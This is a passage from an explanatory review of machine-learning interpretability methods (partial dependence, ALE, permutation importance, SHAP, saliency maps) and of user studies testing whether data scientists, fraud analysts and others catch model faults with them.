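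But the model for the second task was much less readable. It had 4,456 terms. Instead of examining them all, Caruana and colleagues looked at the six that contributed most to the risk for each of three patients. A pattern like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed in a model of that size.

Even a short list of curves needs careful reading, because the curves describe correlations and some would change if the researchers added or removed a feature and retrained. For instance, the pneumonia risk curve jumps slightly at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67, but they could not rule out overfitting or the influence of other variables.

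### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

Many researchers can't replace their model with an additive one. Several tools can still draw a similar curve for each feature after training. The curve is then a summary of the model, and it can be wrong.

The most popular is the partial dependence plot. To find its height at a value v of feature j, the tool sets that feature to v in every row of a dataset, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's outputs:

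PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, other features of row i)

A partial dependence plot works well if the feature is independent of the others, but otherwise it can create impossible rows of data. Molnar's chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a model that uses height and weight. Setting everyone's height to two metres produces two-metre people who weigh less than 50 kg, and the model's outputs for them count as much as any others.

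Another of Molnar's chapters, *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)*, describes a model that shows how misleading this can be. The model outputs x₁ + x₂, except when x₁ is above 0.7 and x₂ is below 0.3, when it outputs 2. Suppose the data are ten rows in which x₁ and x₂ are equal, with values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. No row meets the conditions for the exception, so the model outputs x₁ + x₂ for every row.

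At x₁ = 0.6, the partial dependence is 0.6 plus the average of x₂, for a total of 1.1. At x₁ = 0.8, the three rows with the lowest x₂ fall in the odd corner, where the model outputs 2, and the output for the other seven averages 1.45. The partial dependence is therefore (3 × 2 + 7 × 1.45)/10 = 1.615. The plot rises by 0.515, although the same change in x₁ raises the output by only 0.2 wherever there are data.

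Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoid most of this error. Apley (2016) proposed them in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. The tool divides the feature's range into intervals. For each row in an interval, it calculates how much the output changes when the feature moves from the interval's lower end to its upper end:

change over interval k = average of f(upper end, other features of row i) − f(lower end, other features of row i)

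It adds up these changes from left to right and shifts the curve so that its average is zero. In the example, the interval from 0.6 to 0.8 contains two rows, with x₂ at 0.65 and 0.75. Both give a change of 0.2, which is correct. Taking differences within each row cancels the effect of x₂, whereas averaging the outputs of nearby rows would mix it with the effect of x₁, because x₂ rises along with x₁.

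The odd corner in this example is artificial, but ordinary training can cause the same problem. Apley generated 200 points with x₁ and x₂ nearly equal and an outcome of x₁ + x₂², then fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves. Partial dependence was far too high for small values of x₁, because the tree's outputs were wrong in a region without data. ALE came close to the true effects. Apley then trained neural networks on 50 fresh datasets with some noise added. ALE was close to the truth every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE also needs fewer runs of the model. With 50 points on the curve, partial dependence needs 25 times as many.

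The jump in the partial dependence plot is somewhat useful for finding faults, though, because the model does behave strangely in that corner and the ALE plot doesn't show this. The strange behavior matters if people later use the model on data from that corner. A researcher can plot both curves and investigate where they differ. Molnar has often found the two curves quite similar in practice, even with correlated features.

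Both curves are averages, so opposite effects in two groups can cancel out, as they did in the two-variable function. Drawing a separate curve for each group can reveal this if the researcher knows which groups to compare.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance gives each feature a single number. According to scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the guide to a widely used Python library, the tool first measures the model's score s on a dataset. It then shuffles one column, measures the score again, and repeats this K times. The importance of feature j is the average drop:

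Iⱼ = s − (1/K) × Σ sⱼₖ

In the guide's example, a model of diabetes progression has an R² of 0.356, meaning it accounts for 35.6% of the variation in the outcome. Shuffling body mass index lowers the R² by 0.176, and shuffling blood pressure lowers it by 0.088. These drops measure how much this particular model relies on each feature, but a feature that a bad model ignores could be very important to a better one.

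Shuffling also breaks the links between columns. In the ten-row example, we assume that the true outcome is x₁ + x₂, so the model starts with no error, and we measure importance by the rise in mean squared error, averaged over all possible shuffles. If the model were a plain sum, both features would score 0.165. With the odd corner, x₁ scores 0.382 and x₂ scores 0.130. x₁ looks almost three times as important as x₂ entirely because of combinations that never occur in the data.

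Correlation can also make important features look useless. If two columns carry nearly the same information, shuffling one barely reduces the model's performance because the model can still use the other. The scikit-learn guide shows this with a breast cancer dataset, where the scores, read naively, suggest that no feature matters. It recommends grouping correlated features and keeping one from each group.

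Statisticians have warned about shuffling feature values for years, for example in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019). In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues find extrapolation errors in all non-trivial approaches to measuring importance. They propose replacements that account for the links between features, and a restricted version of ALE.

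### Global surrogate trees

The Society of Actuaries' *Surrogate Models* describes how to build a surrogate for a whole model. The researcher trains the opaque model, runs it on a second dataset, and trains a readable model to predict the opaque model's outputs from the same inputs. The readable model is often a small decision tree. The tree tool in the R package iml defaults to a depth of two, according to R Documentation's *Decision tree surrogate model*, so by default it sorts all inputs into at most four groups.

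The tool reports faithfulness as an R², the share of the variation in the opaque model's outputs that the tree reproduces. A tree can have a high R² and still miss a fault that affects few inputs. For example, if the opaque model's outputs are wrong by one standard deviation for 2% of inputs, a tree that misses this error but matches every other output still has an R² of 0.98.

Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) studied trees that fit a small additive model in each group instead of a single number. These trees suit models that follow different simple rules in different regions, such as the two-variable function with the sign flip. The best ordinary tree of depth two has an R² of only 0.75 on that function.

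### Do people notice a transparent model's mistakes?

The pneumonia case suggests that a readable model exposes its faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested a related idea in four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk. The participants estimated what flats in New York had sold for, with help from a linear model. They all saw the same flats and the same predictions. Some also saw the model's formula, while for others the model was a black box. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. The two-feature formula was:

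price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The formula does not include the number of bedrooms, so it overvalues small flats with many bathrooms. After ten ordinary flats, participants saw a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, and then an invented one with three. The real flat had sold for $649,000, but the model priced it at $1.19 million and the invented one at about $1.5 million.

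In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model's outputs best. On ordinary flats, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model's price. On the three-bathroom flat, people who saw a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. For the two-bathroom flat, this difference was not significant, but people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

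| Experiment | People | What changed | Did seeing the formula make people correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's output first | Yes (p < 0.001) |
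| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The harm was modest, judging by the test statistics, with a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation in the first experiment and a third in the second and fourth. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout of the flat. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit this explanation, but the warning told people exactly what was wrong, so it would probably have helped whatever the cause. The researchers suggest that decision tools should flag unusual cases, ask users for their own estimate first, and hide the formula until someone asks for it.

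These results don't contradict the pneumonia case, because the tasks were different. The participants were members of the public who judged one flat at a time, and nobody asked them whether the formula made sense. Caruana and colleagues checked each curve against medical knowledge. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did something similar when they designed the experiment. They read the formula, saw that it overvalued extra bathrooms, and invented flats to exploit this. They note that finding such a flaw in a black box would have been harder.

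So the same formula helped researchers who were reviewing the model and slightly hindered people who were using it. The evidence for the benefit is much weaker than the evidence for the harm, because it comes from experts describing their own discoveries, with no comparison group that looked for the same faults without readable curves. There is also little evidence that the curves help model builders who lack a doctor's knowledge of what a curve should look like. Those model builders are the group closest to the data scientists who tried InterpretML in a study covered with SHAP below.

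## SHAP, and whether data scientists find planted faults with it

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) explains one output of a model by dividing the credit for it among the input features. The scores add up exactly, like the contributions in an additive model, but SHAP can produce them for a model that was not designed to be readable. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in 2017.

### Dividing the credit

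The method comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to share a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the players are the input features and the winnings are the model's output. Let v(S) be the output when the model knows only the features in the set S. If there are n features, the score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S))

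where the sum covers every set S that leaves out feature j. The fraction in square brackets is the probability that exactly the features in S come before j if the features arrive in random order. The score is therefore the average change in the output when feature j arrives, over all possible orders.

Suppose a model outputs 10 when it knows neither A nor B, 30 when it knows only A, 20 when it knows only B, and 50 when it knows both. There are two possible orders:

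- If A arrives first, it raises the output from 10 to 30, and B then raises it from 30 to 50. A adds 20 and B adds 20.
- If B arrives first, it raises the output from 10 to 20, and A then raises it from 20 to 50. B adds 10 and A adds 30.

A's score is 25, the average of 20 and 30, and B's is 15, the average of 20 and 10. The scores add up to 40, the difference between 10 and 50. A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10. The remaining 10 appears only when the model has both, and the formula splits it equally between them.

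Shapley proved that only this formula meets four conditions at once. The scores add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal scores, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and when two models are added together, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the separate models.

Scores that meet these conditions can still hide how a model works. For the review "Nobody was bored" in the LIME example, if absent words are deleted, SHAP gives "Nobody" 0.4 and the other two words 0. The zero for "was" is correct, unlike LIME's score. But the classifier does use "bored", which lowers the probability of a positive review by 0.4 when "Nobody" is absent and raises it by 0.4 when "Nobody" is present. These effects cancel out, so the scores make "bored" look as irrelevant as "was". The theorems discussed below, alongside heat maps, set more general limits on what feature attributions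 can reveal.

The formula also requires the model's output for every set of features. With 20 features there are over a million sets, and each extra feature doubles the number. Tree SHAP avoids most of this work by using the structure of decision trees. Kernel SHAP computes the output for only a sample of the sets, then fits a weighted linear formula much as LIME does. Its weights are chosen so that the coefficients approach the Shapley values.

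### Simulating an absent feature

Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP has to fill in values for the features it leaves out. The usual method takes those values from the rows of a background dataset, runs the model with each set, and averages the outputs. The scores then show how much each feature contributes to the difference between the model's output and its average output for that background. Using a different background can reverse the scores' signs.

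Suppose a linear loan model adds 0.02 to the approval score for every £1,000 of income, and an applicant earns £40,000. If the background is all applicants, who earn £30,000 on average, income gets a SHAP score of +0.2. If the background is only approved applicants, who earn £50,000 on average, income gets −0.2. Both scores are correct, but nobody can interpret either without knowing the background.

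Values taken from unrelated rows can also create the impossible combinations that spoil partial dependence plots. The earlier example had ten rows in which x₁ and x₂ were equal, and a model that output x₁ + x₂ except in one corner that had no data. For the row where both are 0.85, the output is 0.7 above average, and the two features contribute equally. But SHAP gives x₁ a score of 0.5 and x₂ only 0.2, because it runs the model in that corner when it simulates the absence of x₂.

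A second method fills the gap using only rows that match the applicant on the known features. This avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to features that the model ignores. Suppose the data list each income in both pounds and dollars, and the model uses only the pounds. The dollar figure reveals the income in pounds, so each column gets half the credit. With the first method, the dollar column gets zero. With the second, sex can get a nonzero score even if the model ignores it, because men and women may have different incomes. Someone checking a model for discrimination therefore needs to know which method the software used.

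### From local scores to a ranking

SHAP's best-known global chart ranks the features by their average absolute score. If φⱼ(i) is the score of feature j for row i of a dataset with m rows, the importance of the feature is

Iⱼ = (1/m) × Σ |φⱼ(i)|

This average doesn't show the direction of each effect or how the effects vary between people. The four invented features below would all have bars of the same length.

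| Effect on the output | Average absolute score | Range | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 for everyone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Adds 2 for half the people and subtracts 2 for the rest | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Adds 20 for one person in 10 and nothing for the rest | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Adds 200 for one person in 100 and nothing for the rest | 2 | 200 | 0 |

The last two columns use alternatives that Okeson, Caruana and colleagues tried out on machine learning developers in *Summarize with Caution*. The range is the highest score minus the lowest. The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, so it leaves out effects that apply to very few people. Another alternative is the share of people for whom the feature is among the three with the largest absolute scores.

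The choice of summary also changes how features rank on real data. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by average absolute score but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain had a higher average than weekly working hours (0.73 versus 0.43) but was among the top three features for fewer people (20% versus 34%).

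In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who had used such tools, nine of whom had used SHAP. All ten used the standard ranking, although some knew of its problems. They used it to get a first impression of a model, check that the top features matched their expectations, choose which features to examine further, and explain the model to others.

Seven of the ten then took part in a second study. They first looked at a notebook with the standard ranking and SHAP's more detailed plots, and then at one that added the three other rankings. Each time, they described what the model had learned, how they would explain it to someone who wasn't a developer, and what they would do next to debug it.

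Five of the seven participants looked for places where the rankings disagreed. One found that a few outliers had pushed capital gain up the standard ranking. Another, working with a model of death risk trained on health records, found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, implausibly low values that suggest missing or mistyped data. Nobody had planted these problems. The participants also became less sure that they understood the models. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the standard ranking makes models look simpler than they are.

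The evidence is still limited. Every participant saw the extra rankings second, so some of the discoveries may have come from spending longer with the data. Several also worried that comparing rankings would take too much time at work.

### When SHAP and other tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used LIME, SHAP or gradient-based methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. When comparing explanations, they mostly looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. All but one thought the numerical scores from different methods could not be compared directly.

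Two tools can disagree without either being wrong. In the two-variable function from the first section, the output is x₁ when x₂ is positive and −x₁ otherwise. At (0.5, 0.4), the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and a sufficiently local linear fit has the same coefficients. SHAP gives both features 0.25 if the background covers the whole region evenly. Unlike the gradient, SHAP divides the difference between the output at this point, 0.5, and the average output, 0, among the features. Knowing only x₁ or only x₂ would leave the expected output at 0, so SHAP splits the difference equally.

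Krishna and colleagues measured how often explanation methods disagree. One of their measures, feature agreement, is the fraction of the k most important features that two explanations share. Rank agreement counts only shared features that have the same position in both explanations. They ran six methods on models for tables, text and images, with enough samples that random variation was not the main cause of disagreement. On a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed much better on photos divided into large patches, with a feature agreement of 0.95.

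Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of explanations for a neural network that predicted whether criminal defendants would get a high risk score. Thirteen of the participants were from universities and 12 from companies. When they saw a disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on, if either. They chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was one of the options, and a method called Gradient × Input in 7.0%.

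Their reasons had little to do with checking the model. In 33% of the answers, they preferred a method for its theory or because it was published more recently. In 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Choosing this way would lead them to reject a correct explanation of a model with a surprising fault. In another 23%, they said LIME and SHAP were better for tabular data.

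Krishna and colleagues also asked how people resolved such disagreements at work. They report that 86% relied on arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know what to do, but this figure covers only the 14 people who had met the problem. Seven had personal rules, five had no method, and two proposed measuring something such as faithfulness.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. Researchers would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods can give the same misleading explanation.

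### Eleven data scientists look for problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use SHAP or InterpretML to find problems in a model. They first interviewed six data scientists about difficulties in their work, then built those difficulties into the 1994 census data and the questions about it.

The 11 participants worked at a large technology company and included researchers, data scientists and an intern. Five used SHAP and six used InterpretML's additive model. Each received a printed tutorial and a notebook with the data, a trained model and the tool's charts. They explored these and then answered ten questions, six of which concerned the problems below. Kaur and colleagues credited a participant with finding a problem if their answer mentioned any confusion, suspicion or need for more tests.

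| Problem | How it appeared in the study | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled values | For 10% of the people who earned over $50,000, the age had become 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicated categories | Federal employees appeared under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours were in four groups, such as 30–60 and 60–90 | 3 of 11 |
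| Outdated data | A question asked if the model would still work today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | A question asked how to improve the model based on 20 mistakes | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that people found an average of 2.5 problems each, although the counts in the table give 2.6. Both figures overstate how well people did with the charts, because the two problems that most people found were not faults planted in the data. Anyone who knows that the records date from 1994 can doubt whether the model still works, and the question about the 20 mistakes tested whether people realised that they had too little evidence. Participants had 44 chances to notice something about the four faults in the data, and did so 11 times.

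They also had considerable help, because for each of these faults a question asked how the affected feature was related to income. The ages of 38 produced a visible spike in the charts, but seven people looked at the relationship between age and income without raising any doubts. One wrote of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another compared averages in the data, found that they matched the SHAP chart, and concluded that nothing was wrong. However, the fault was in the data and the model had learned it, so the two would match anyway. The chart described the model correctly, but the participant drew the wrong conclusion from it.

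On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0. Some trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. But two participants largely stopped relying on their tool because it didn't explain things as clearly as they expected.

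### Charts with rearranged names

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. The survey used the same data, models and tools, but participants saw prepared charts instead of working in a notebook. About half of each tool's users saw normal charts. The rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important and vice versa.

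Of the eight outcomes that Kaur and colleagues had committed to analysing in advance, the rearrangement clearly changed only one. People who saw the rearranged names were less confident that the model was reasonable. This drop occurred with both tools. The other results were:

| Outcome | Normal or rearranged names | InterpretML or SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the charts | No significant difference | Better with InterpretML |
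| Confidence in understanding the charts | No significant difference | Higher with InterpretML |
| Mental workload | No significant difference | Lower with InterpretML |
| Confidence that the explanations were reasonable | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Readiness of the model for use | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Suspicions about the data or model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
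| Suspicions about the tool | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Across all the groups, 18.3% of participants rated the model's readiness low and 14.2% were neutral, so about two-thirds leaned towards deploying it. Many relied on their intuition, and some made up a story to fit the charts. One person who saw rearranged names decided it made sense for a married, white graduate with a full-time job to have a high income.

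Only 5.6% of participants could accurately describe what the score axis measured on the chart for a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the global chart. About half got each axis wrong, often by mistaking the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data. More experienced people read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model, but the link between experience and lower confidence in the model was fairly weak (correlation −0.27). One of the people worried by the spike in the age chart had only two months' experience.

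The study is good evidence that data scientists can miss a fault even when they are looking at it. It doesn't show whether the tools helped, because no group worked without one. A list of the job categories would have shown the three names for federal employees side by side, and a count of people by age would have shown too many 38-year-olds. Participants given only these might have found at least as many faults as those with SHAP.

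The comparison between the tools is also limited because they explained different models. SHAP would have taken too long on the additive model used with InterpretML, so Kaur and colleagues used it on a boosted-tree model. The models were about equally accurate, at 0.904 with SHAP and 0.907 with InterpretML, but any differences in the results could be due to the charts, the models or both. Several of the researchers had also helped develop InterpretML or the method behind it.

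### A similar test at a bank

In *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools*, a master's thesis written at the Dutch bank ING, Baghele (2021) adapted the test for ten data scientists. Half used SHAP and half used an additive model. Baghele replaced the census records with data on people who had borrowed against their homes, because the tools' own examples use the census data and participants might have recognised the changes.

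This time, nine of the ten noticed the badly filled values, which again caused a spike in the charts. But only one noticed the duplicated categories, two noticed the redundant features, and one noticed the arbitrary categories. One person noticed the outliers, a problem Baghele had added. On average, the participants rated their likelihood of deploying the model at 2.85 out of 7, much lower than would be expected from the ratings in Kaur and colleagues' survey.

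It is unclear why the filled values were so much easier to find. The spike may have been more obvious in the new data, or people who work at a bank may be more suspicious of a credit model. Baghele also counted participants as successful if they said they would investigate something, even if they didn't find the cause. Several people noticed an oddity and then moved on. One doubted that two columns with nearly the same name were different, but still described their effects separately. Baghele's study had no group without a tool either, so it can't show how much of the success came from the charts.

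### Fraud analysts and a more realistic test

Two studies of fraud analysts did compare decisions made with and without explanations. They tested whether explanations help people make decisions with a model, not whether they help people find faults in it. The analysts work for an online shop whose model gives each purchase a fraud score. The shop automatically accepts low-scoring purchases and rejects high-scoring ones, and the analysts decide on the rest.

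In the first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three professional analysts judged 1,300 past purchases, chosen so that half were fraudulent. The analysts saw either the purchase details alone, the details and the model's score, or the details, the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed six features and came from SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter, another tool for models made of decision trees.

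The score alone made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy from 62.0% to 51.0%, about as good as tossing a coin. With SHAP, accuracy recovered to 59.7%, but none of the tools produced a statistically significant improvement over the score alone. Even the 11-point drop had a p-value of 0.08, which counted as significant only because the study used a lenient threshold.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts and new purchases, and made it more like the real job. About 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, which is the true rate for purchases that analysts review, and the analysts could pass a difficult case to a senior colleague. Each condition had 500 purchases, up from 200 or 300. They also included two sham conditions, in which the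 "explanation" listed random features or irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also measured the money that mistakes would cost the shop:

share of revenue lost = (0.8 × value of legitimate purchases blocked + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all legitimate purchases)

Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. These amounts reflect lost customers, fees and the risk of attracting more fraud, as well as the purchase itself. Each legitimate purchase is worth four times its price because the customer may return. Accuracy treats both mistakes as equally bad, and with 15% fraud an analyst could reach 85% accuracy by approving everything.

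| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, first study | Time, first study | Accuracy, second study | Time, second study | Revenue lost, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 s | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 s | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 8.9% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 s | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 s | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 10.0% |
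| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 s | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 11.6% |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 9.7% |

The score now improved accuracy, reversing the earlier conclusion, and it still saved time. The apparent benefit of the explanations disappeared, as none of the three tools significantly changed accuracy or the revenue lost compared with the score alone. The sham explanations did about as well as the real ones. SHAP slowed the analysts down by about 16 seconds per purchase and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Even so, the analysts said they were sure of their decision 36% of the time with LIME and 33% with TreeInterpreter, compared with 24% with the score alone.

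Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, so we can't tell which change caused the different result. The two studies' results are also closer than they look. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the first study as finding a significant gain from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues, who ran it, reported no significant gain over the score alone. The results differed mainly in the effect of the score itself.

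Another weakness is that the analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the sham ones last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations. This could partly explain why they were slower with SHAP. In the version of the paper published in 2024, Amarasinghe and colleagues add that the analysts received no feedback on their decisions during the experiment, although they would at work. With feedback, they might have learned when an explanation was useful.

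An earlier experiment with SHAP had seemed more encouraging. Five anaesthetists were better at predicting dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery when they had a model's prediction with SHAP scores. But as Amarasinghe and colleagues point out, the comparison was with their results when they had neither, so the prediction alone may have produced the whole improvement.

*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes another test in which explanations increased people's confidence but not their performance. The task was a simplified version of matching research papers with suitable reviewers. Participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods mostly thought the highlights helped, but they made worse decisions than those who saw only the model's score. Highlights that marked similar passages in the two documents, and were not meant to explain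 the model, did improve decisions.

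## Heat maps for image classifiers

Feature attributions for an image usually appear as a heat map, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel or region by its score. Captum and similar packages offer many kinds of heat map. The four below all use gradients, so they are white-box tools.

### Four kinds of map

The simplest heat map uses the plain gradient. If S(x) is the network's score for a class such as "wolf", the map shows the gradient of S with respect to each pixel, ∂S/∂x. These maps often look speckled, because a deep network's gradient can differ sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients.

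The gradient can also be close to zero for a pixel that matters. Once a network is almost certain of its answer, a small change to any one pixel makes little difference. Integrated Gradients deals with this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, to the real image:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the real image gradually replaces the baseline. The scores add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

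Take f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Partway along the path, the input is (2α, 3α), and the gradient is 3α for x₁ and 2α for x₂. The average of α between 0 and 1 is ½, so the scores are:

- x₁: 2 × (3 × ½) = 3
- x₂: 3 × (2 × ½) = 3

The Integrated Gradients scores add up to 6, which is the output. The plain gradient at (2, 3) is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.3, while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it by 0.2. Integrated Gradients instead divides up the whole output, and its scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), they would be 2 and 3.

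A pixel with the same value as the baseline always scores zero, because the first factor in the formula is zero. With a black baseline, the map can't highlight a black mark even if the mark determines the classifier's answer.

Grad-CAM works on regions instead of pixels. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a set of small grids, A¹, A², and so on, each of which responds to some pattern at different places in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of S over the cells of each grid to get a weight wₖ, and then combines the grids:

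map = max(0, Σ wₖ × Aᵏ)

The grids are much coarser than the image, so the map shows roughly where the evidence for the class is, without fine detail.

### Randomising the network

A map can look convincing without depending on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested for this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, working down from the output layer, and checked whether the maps changed. Second, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

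Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, barely changed when the weights were randomized. The same was true of maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation produces clean, attractive pictures, but they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a model.

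The results for Integrated Gradients depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured them. The outline of a bird remained visible after they randomised many layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But when they kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Without the signs, someone could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained network's.

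### Replies to the test

The signed results were partly a response to criticism. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to develop Integrated Gradients, replied that the finding for that method resulted from dropping the signs of the scores and counting black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical image of a handwritten digit and score zero whatever the network does. When only the other pixels were counted, still with absolute scores, the correlation fell to about 0.4, the same as when one image is multiplied by two unrelated sets of random numbers. Sundararajan and Taly did not claim that the maps were trustworthy, and they agreed that how people read them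 needed more work.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attributed failures on these checks to the choice of images. If a picture contains a single centred object, a random network and a trained one may both respond to the object, so similar maps would be correct. They built images from two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both photos for the random one, so it passed the check.

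The third objection, raised by Binder, Weber and colleagues in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), is that a map of pure noise scores extremely well, because two noise maps never resemble each other. A method whose maps change more when the weights are randomised, like the one proposed in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), is therefore not necessarily more faithful. Randomising a layer may also leave much of the network's behaviour intact, in which case a faithful map should stay similar too. In one network with connections that bypass layers, the scores for 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores after Binder and colleagues randomised a layer.

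Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map scored highest and measured how far the network's confidence fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation was more faithful than the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, though it had ranked below both in the sanity checks. This measure is also imperfect, because blurred images are unnatural. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass. None of the critics disputes that a map used to find a model's faults has to depend on the model.

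### Four faults

A heat map must depend on the model it explains, but that is only a minimum requirement. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) planted four faults and tested whether maps from 15 methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, revealed them. It measured how alike two maps look on a scale where 1 means identical.

To test whether heat maps reveal reliance on a spurious cue, researchers pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal that went with them, so it had clearly learned to use the background. Most of the heat maps highlighted the background. Their similarity to a reference map was between 0.78 and 0.98, but the reference was partly built from each method's own map of the background without the animal. A method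 that only marked edges could do well on this measure. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82 and the plain gradient 0.83, so the test doesn't separate methods that detect the fault from those that only mark edges in the background.

To test whether heat maps reveal wrong labels, one study reversed 10% of the training labels. For each mislabelled image, it compared the resulting network's map with one from a network trained with the right label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. Both networks may have relied on the same part of the image, such as a dog, but in that case the map can't show a researcher that the label is wrong.

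Researchers replaced the weights of a trained network with random ones, as a software bug might. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced nearly the same maps when only the upper layers were random, which agrees with the sanity checks. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that random weights do change the maps from methods that leave the gradient calculation unmodified.

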